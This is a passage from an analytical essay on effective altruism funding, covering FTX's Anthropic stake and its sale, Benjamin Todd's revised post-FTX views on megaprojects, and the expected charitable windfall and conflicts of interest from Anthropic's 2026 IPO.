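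Bankman-Fried probably didn't get the idea from the forum. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* that mutual acquaintances had introduced him to Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei soon after Amodei left OpenAI to start the company. Both men were concerned about the risks of powerful AI. Other donors had already invested in Anthropic. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led its previous funding round in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part.

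When FTX went bankrupt, its administrators took over its Anthropic shares and sold them in 2024 to repay customers. According to court documents described in The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*, 24 buyers in the first sale agreed to take 29.5 million shares, about two-thirds of the stake. An Abu Dhabi investment company bought $500 million worth, and Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had once worked, bought $100 million. A second sale brought the total to about $1.34 billion, or 2.7 times what FTX had paid.

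By November 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to go public, FTX's stake in the company would have been worth more than $30 billion at the proposed share price. That is about two-thirds of Todd's estimate of the whole movement's wealth in 2021. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) gives a much higher figure because it applies FTX's 2024 share of the company to a valuation of $1.5 trillion, without accounting for the shares Anthropic has issued since.

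The forum's suggestion turned out to be a better investment than anyone there could have expected. It is much harder to call it a philanthropic success, because its purpose was to give people who worried about AI some influence over an AI company, and the administrators had to sell to whoever would pay. Bankman-Fried was also illegally using customers' money for many other investments at the time, so the profit is no evidence that an honest donor could have afforded the same risk.

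### What was running by 2026

Of the AI proposals, training large models for alignment research has most clearly grown past $100 million a year. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and a company of that size spends far more than Todd's threshold on its models. It is debatable how much of that spending should count as AI safety, because Anthropic sells the same models that its safety researchers study. This work didn't grow out of the forum's discussion, since Anthropic already seemed to be planning it.

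Redwood Research, which the forum had picked out as the group with room to grow, also received support from Open Philanthropy for its alignment research in 2022, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. This was the kind of grant to an existing organisation that Open Philanthropy made before anyone talked about megaprojects.

The Nucleic Acid Observatory started in 2022 as a project at MIT's Media Lab, with far less than the $1.4 billion its full version would have needed. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), someone who had run it wrote that expanding a programme takes time, however much money is available. The post also recommended giving more straight away, so that organisations could prepare before Anthropic's staff began to donate. A commenter on the post put the movement's total spending at about $900 million a year, roughly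 double Todd's figure for 2021. Donations could grow much further, since Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

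## How the call was reassessed after FTX collapsed

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Bankman-Fried's fortune disappeared within days, and the staff of the Future Fund resigned, as did MacAskill, an unpaid adviser to the fund. Charities had planned around grants that the fund had promised but not yet paid, and they lost that money. MacAskill wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that if there had been fraud, the people responsible had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community".

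A commenter under *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a forum post from December 2025, put the fund's total awards at roughly $150 million to $200 million. That fits the $132 million it had reported by mid-2022. Todd had put the FTX team's share at $16.5 billion, so most of what the movement lost was money it had expected but never received. FTX's administrators could also demand back grants that charities had already received, especially if the money was unspent. Some groups returned their grants voluntarily. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, repaid money in a settlement.

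People had also made plans that relied on FTX's money. One forum commenter recalled community members leaving well-paid jobs to start AI safety organisations. A few months later, funding fell back to its earlier level, with many more people competing for it. The commenter guessed that perhaps hundreds of people had made costly career decisions that only made sense with FTX's money.

### What Todd changed his mind about

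In early 2023 Todd published a long list of lessons from the collapse. He thought the movement's capital had fallen about threefold since the previous summer, but that the value of an extra dollar had only roughly doubled, because the movement could still expect new donations. The funding bar had doubled as well, so projects that had barely seemed worth funding no longer did. Open Philanthropy estimated that about 45% of recent longtermist grants would fall below its new bar.

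In July 2022 Todd had guessed that the longtermist bar stood at 3 units. Doubling it gives 6, still well below his guess of 10 for 2015. By his figures, money was much scarcer than a few months earlier but easier to get than when he first said the movement had plenty.

Todd's 2021 surplus example can be used to estimate roughly how much surplus was left. A threefold fall from $50 billion leaves $16.7 billion, which yields $333 million a year at 2%. After the $225 million wage bill, the surplus is about $108 million, enough for one megaproject, instead of $775 million. The real surplus may have been lower, because Todd measured the fall from mid-2022, when markets had already dropped. A threefold fall from any starting point below about $34 billion leaves no surplus.

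Scarcer money also changes Todd's comparison of three large projects with ten medium ones, because each leftover dollar does more good. The large projects come out ahead only if a dollar left over from the medium projects does less than half as much good as a dollar spent on them. If it did 0.4 times as much good before the crash, the medium projects and the leftover money together yielded 180 units, against 200 for the large projects. If the crash doubled that figure to 0.8, they yield 260, and the medium projects come out ahead. The crash reverses the result only for donors who already had fairly good uses for the leftover money. If it would have gone to something as weak as green energy research, at about 0.1, the large projects stay ahead even when its value doubles.

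Todd also lost some confidence in the movement's ability to run ambitious projects, and he no longer treated financial success as a sign of competence. He thought the movement might do better to go slower for a while and choose work with quicker feedback and less potential for harm. FTX had nudged him towards favouring very high ambition and rapid growth. He reversed that shift and said that one example had probably never justified it.

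Todd now gave more weight to governance and character. He wanted larger organisations to have boards that "actually try to evaluate the CEO", and he suggested that charities might refuse money from organisations without adequate governance. He also advised against high-stakes plans that rely on people being unusually honest or prudent. That advice counts against giving a new organisation $100 million a year because its founder seems exceptional, unless someone else has the power to stop the founder.

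Todd still thought people should aim high, as long as failure couldn't do much harm. A donor or founder who is small compared with a cause can reasonably back long shots, since others will carry on the work. He didn't blame this view for the fraud. Bankman-Fried's stated attitude to risk was extreme even within the movement, and Todd thought the fraud had probably been a bad bet by Bankman-Fried's own standards.

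He also did not see how the movement could avoid depending on billionaires. He estimated that one billionaire gave as much as 5,000 Google engineers donating 30% of their income, and said that 5,000 was more people than the whole community. But by his own 2021 estimate the community had 7,400 active members, though fewer than 5,000 of them were highly engaged. The comparison also seems to overstate how much a billionaire can give. If each engineer earned $200,000, all 5,000 would give $300 million a year, and a billionaire with $1 billion could match that for less than four years. For a fortune as large as Moskovitz's, though, the comparison is reasonable.

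Todd helped revise 80,000 Hours' advice in May 2023. The revision moved founding new projects from the priority paths, the careers 80,000 Hours recommended most highly, to a section for work that was "high-impact but especially competitive". It did so because funding had been lost and because so many people had recently started projects that one more was probably worth less. The second reason would have applied even if FTX had survived, and it suggests that the shortage of founders Todd complained about in 2021 had eased.

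The charity still thought many people were too unambitious about doing good, but it wrote more about how ambition can go wrong. It advised readers to generally limit possible harm before seeking large gains. It also presented Bankman-Fried as a negative example of earning to give, and began more carefully vetting the people it featured.

### Whether the loss was foreseeable

Todd distinguished the obvious risk of a cryptocurrency crash from the unexpected fraud that wiped out everything at once. He had warned in 2021 that a crash could cut FTX's value by 90%, and he thought the movement would probably have coped with that. In early 2022, about 40 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had put the chance of FTX defaulting on any customer funds that year at 1%. He doubted that more planning would have produced a much higher figure, or that even a 10% estimate would have led to action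 that made a big difference.

Critics thought the movement should have held itself to a higher standard. In the forum discussion *How could we have avoided this*, one complaint was that people who spent their careers on unlikely catastrophes hadn't applied the same thinking to themselves. Someone quoted an argument from the early days of Covid that a 10% chance of disaster should have been the headline. Another participant replied by citing the Metaculus forecast. Under *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, a commenter conceded that the fraud was strange but called the failure of a young, fast-growing company "decidedly predictable".

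By Todd's own numbers, the difference between a crash and a fraud matters less for the budget than he implied. An 80% fall in FTX's value would have cut the surplus in his 2021 example to about $510 million a year, and a fall to zero cuts it to about $445 million. The crash he considered fairly likely could therefore have caused most of the damage to the movement's expected income. The further drop to $108 million requires losses among the other donors, presumably in technology shares and cryptocurrency, which he had also warned about.

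The fraud caused harms that a crash would not have, including demands for repayment and a badly damaged reputation. But people who had hired staff or left jobs because they expected future grants were vulnerable to either. Someone deciding whether to leave a secure job for a Future Fund project could have acted on a 10% chance of default, even if the movement as a whole could not.

Saving more of the FTX money might not have helped charities. A commenter under *The funding conversation we left unfinished* thought that much of it might still have been there if people had listened to the economist Philip Trammell, who argued for investing donations until a more important time. But unspent money was what the administrators could most easily recover, as another commenter pointed out, so savings would have protected charities only if they had come from other donors.

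### A larger fortune

By late 2025 effective altruists were again discussing the donations they expected from people at one company, this time Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported the co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth in January, after Dario Amodei wrote about it. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledge at $37.8 billion in March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. By October the pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion, according to Sataua (2026).

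Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. One commenter had given the company a 30% chance of listing by the end of 2028. The table shows what the promised shares were worth at the issue price, using figures from Canelakes (2026), *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Some of these figures are estimates by the news site TechCrunch, rescaled here to the $83 issue price.

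| Source of money | $ billion at $83 a share | What could delay or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% pledge | 112 | Founders can revoke it, and may be unable to sell for up to a year |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 70 | The company has set no timetable for grants |
| Anthropic's match of employees' donations | 46 | It depends on what employees pledge |
| Shares pledged by employees | 20 | Many can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
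| Total | 248 | |

The founders' pledge alone is about 2.4 times Todd's estimate of the movement's wealth in 2021. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Todd counted only donors guided by effective altruism, and Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, another co-founder, have distanced themselves from the movement. Many ties remain, though. Transformer reported that Dario Amodei and another co-founder, Jack Clark, had publicly pledged at least 10% of their income to effective charities, and that nearly 30 employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February.

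In its filing, Anthropic described the founders' promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. David Callahan, editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy, but he expected the founders to follow through eventually. Employees may also put shares into donor-advised funds, which give an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money to charities.

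The money depends on one share price, as FTX's did. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November. The drop cut the total in the table by about $28 billion, more than Forbes's estimate of Moskovitz's fortune in 2021.

Anthropic differs from FTX in important ways. It sells a product that earns real revenue, and Jeff Kaufman, who wrote *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, told Transformer that nobody would claw back donations of legitimately earned shares even if the whole industry collapsed. A listed company must also publish accounts, which provides some of the governance Todd wanted. But Todd had also resolved to be warier of people in controversial, lightly regulated industries during a boom, and that describes AI in 2026 quite well.

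### Who would spend it, and when

In 2021, Todd had named grantmakers among the people the movement lacked, and they were still scarce in 2026. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, counted perhaps 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. Coefficient Giving, where Hazell works, expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI projects in 2026, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Divided among all the grantmakers Hazell counted, that would be about $17 million to $33 million each.

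Coefficient Giving's experience suggests that more staff could find more good projects. It tripled its technical AI safety team, and its grants in that area rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. Its staff thought the good done per dollar had stayed about the same. They were judging their own grants while trying to recruit, so their view is encouraging but not strong evidence.

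Another forum writer was more pessimistic and estimated that the remaining opportunities in AI safety were already several times worse than the average grant, and that doubling the field's spending would roughly halve their value again. If "several" means three, leftover money is worth about a third as much as money in an average project. If that average project is one of Todd's medium ones, ten of them plus the leftover money now yield 167 units, compared with 200 for three large ones. The large projects come out ahead again, provided they still lose only a third of their cost-effectiveness.

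Calls for such projects soon followed. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately*, a forum post from June 2026, warned that billions of dollars were coming and "we're not ready for it". It drew on an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. The Associated Press (2026) reported Ransohoff's rough estimate that leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. At Todd's threshold, that would pay for 370 megaprojects, although much of the money will go to causes outside the movement.

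*We need unhobbled donors*, from May 2026, even used the word "megaprojects", but it proposed a different division of labour. It argued that very large donors would mostly expand existing organisations, so smaller donors should start new ones for them to choose from. This applies Todd's earlier remark that large projects might need a bigger pipeline of small ones. It also exposes the founders of those small projects to the risk that the large donors never arrive, which is how people got hurt in 2022.

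Kaufman's argument for giving early carries less of that risk, because the donor bears the consequences of being wrong. Suppose other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and a donor has $200,000. Giving it all this year, instead of half each year, raises this year's budget from $1.1 million to $1.2 million, or 9%. The same $100,000 would add only 1% to next year's budget. One commenter objected that large funders should already have moved money between years to even out such differences, and was surprised that they could have misjudged the new donations so badly.

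At least one large funder did adjust. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, and both organisations lowered their funding bars, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*. The Associated Press reported that the decision reflected an expectation of much more money for this kind of work. GiveDirectly has also prepared for this by raising money to build a supply chain for phones that cost about $15 each, because people need mobile phones to receive its cash transfers.

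### Dependence on donors from the AI industry

In January 2025 Todd wrote that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, and that many organisations relied on it for about 80% of their budgets. He called this "an extreme degree of centralisation". New donors from Anthropic would reduce the field's dependence on Good Ventures, but the field would then rely more on people whose wealth comes from a company it is supposed to scrutinise.

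A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* feared that charities would avoid positions, such as support for pausing AI development, that might upset donors with a large financial stake in AI. Grantmakers, the commenter added, might also steer other clients' money away from those causes. The commenter suggested that charities disclose how much they receive from these donors and cap it as a share of their budgets, and that groups doing especially sensitive work refuse major gifts from them altogether. Another commenter thought the discussion premature, arguing that Bankman-Fried had been unusual in handing out money so freely. Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn had kept control of their giving, and this commenter expected that Anthropic's founders would probably do the same.

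That might limit careless spending, but it wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. In February 2026 Anthropic recommended that independent bodies with no financial interest in an AI company review its safety claims. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on that policy, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the non-profits best placed to do the reviewing. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions. Three other AI safety groups, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had no published policy on donations from AI companies' employees.
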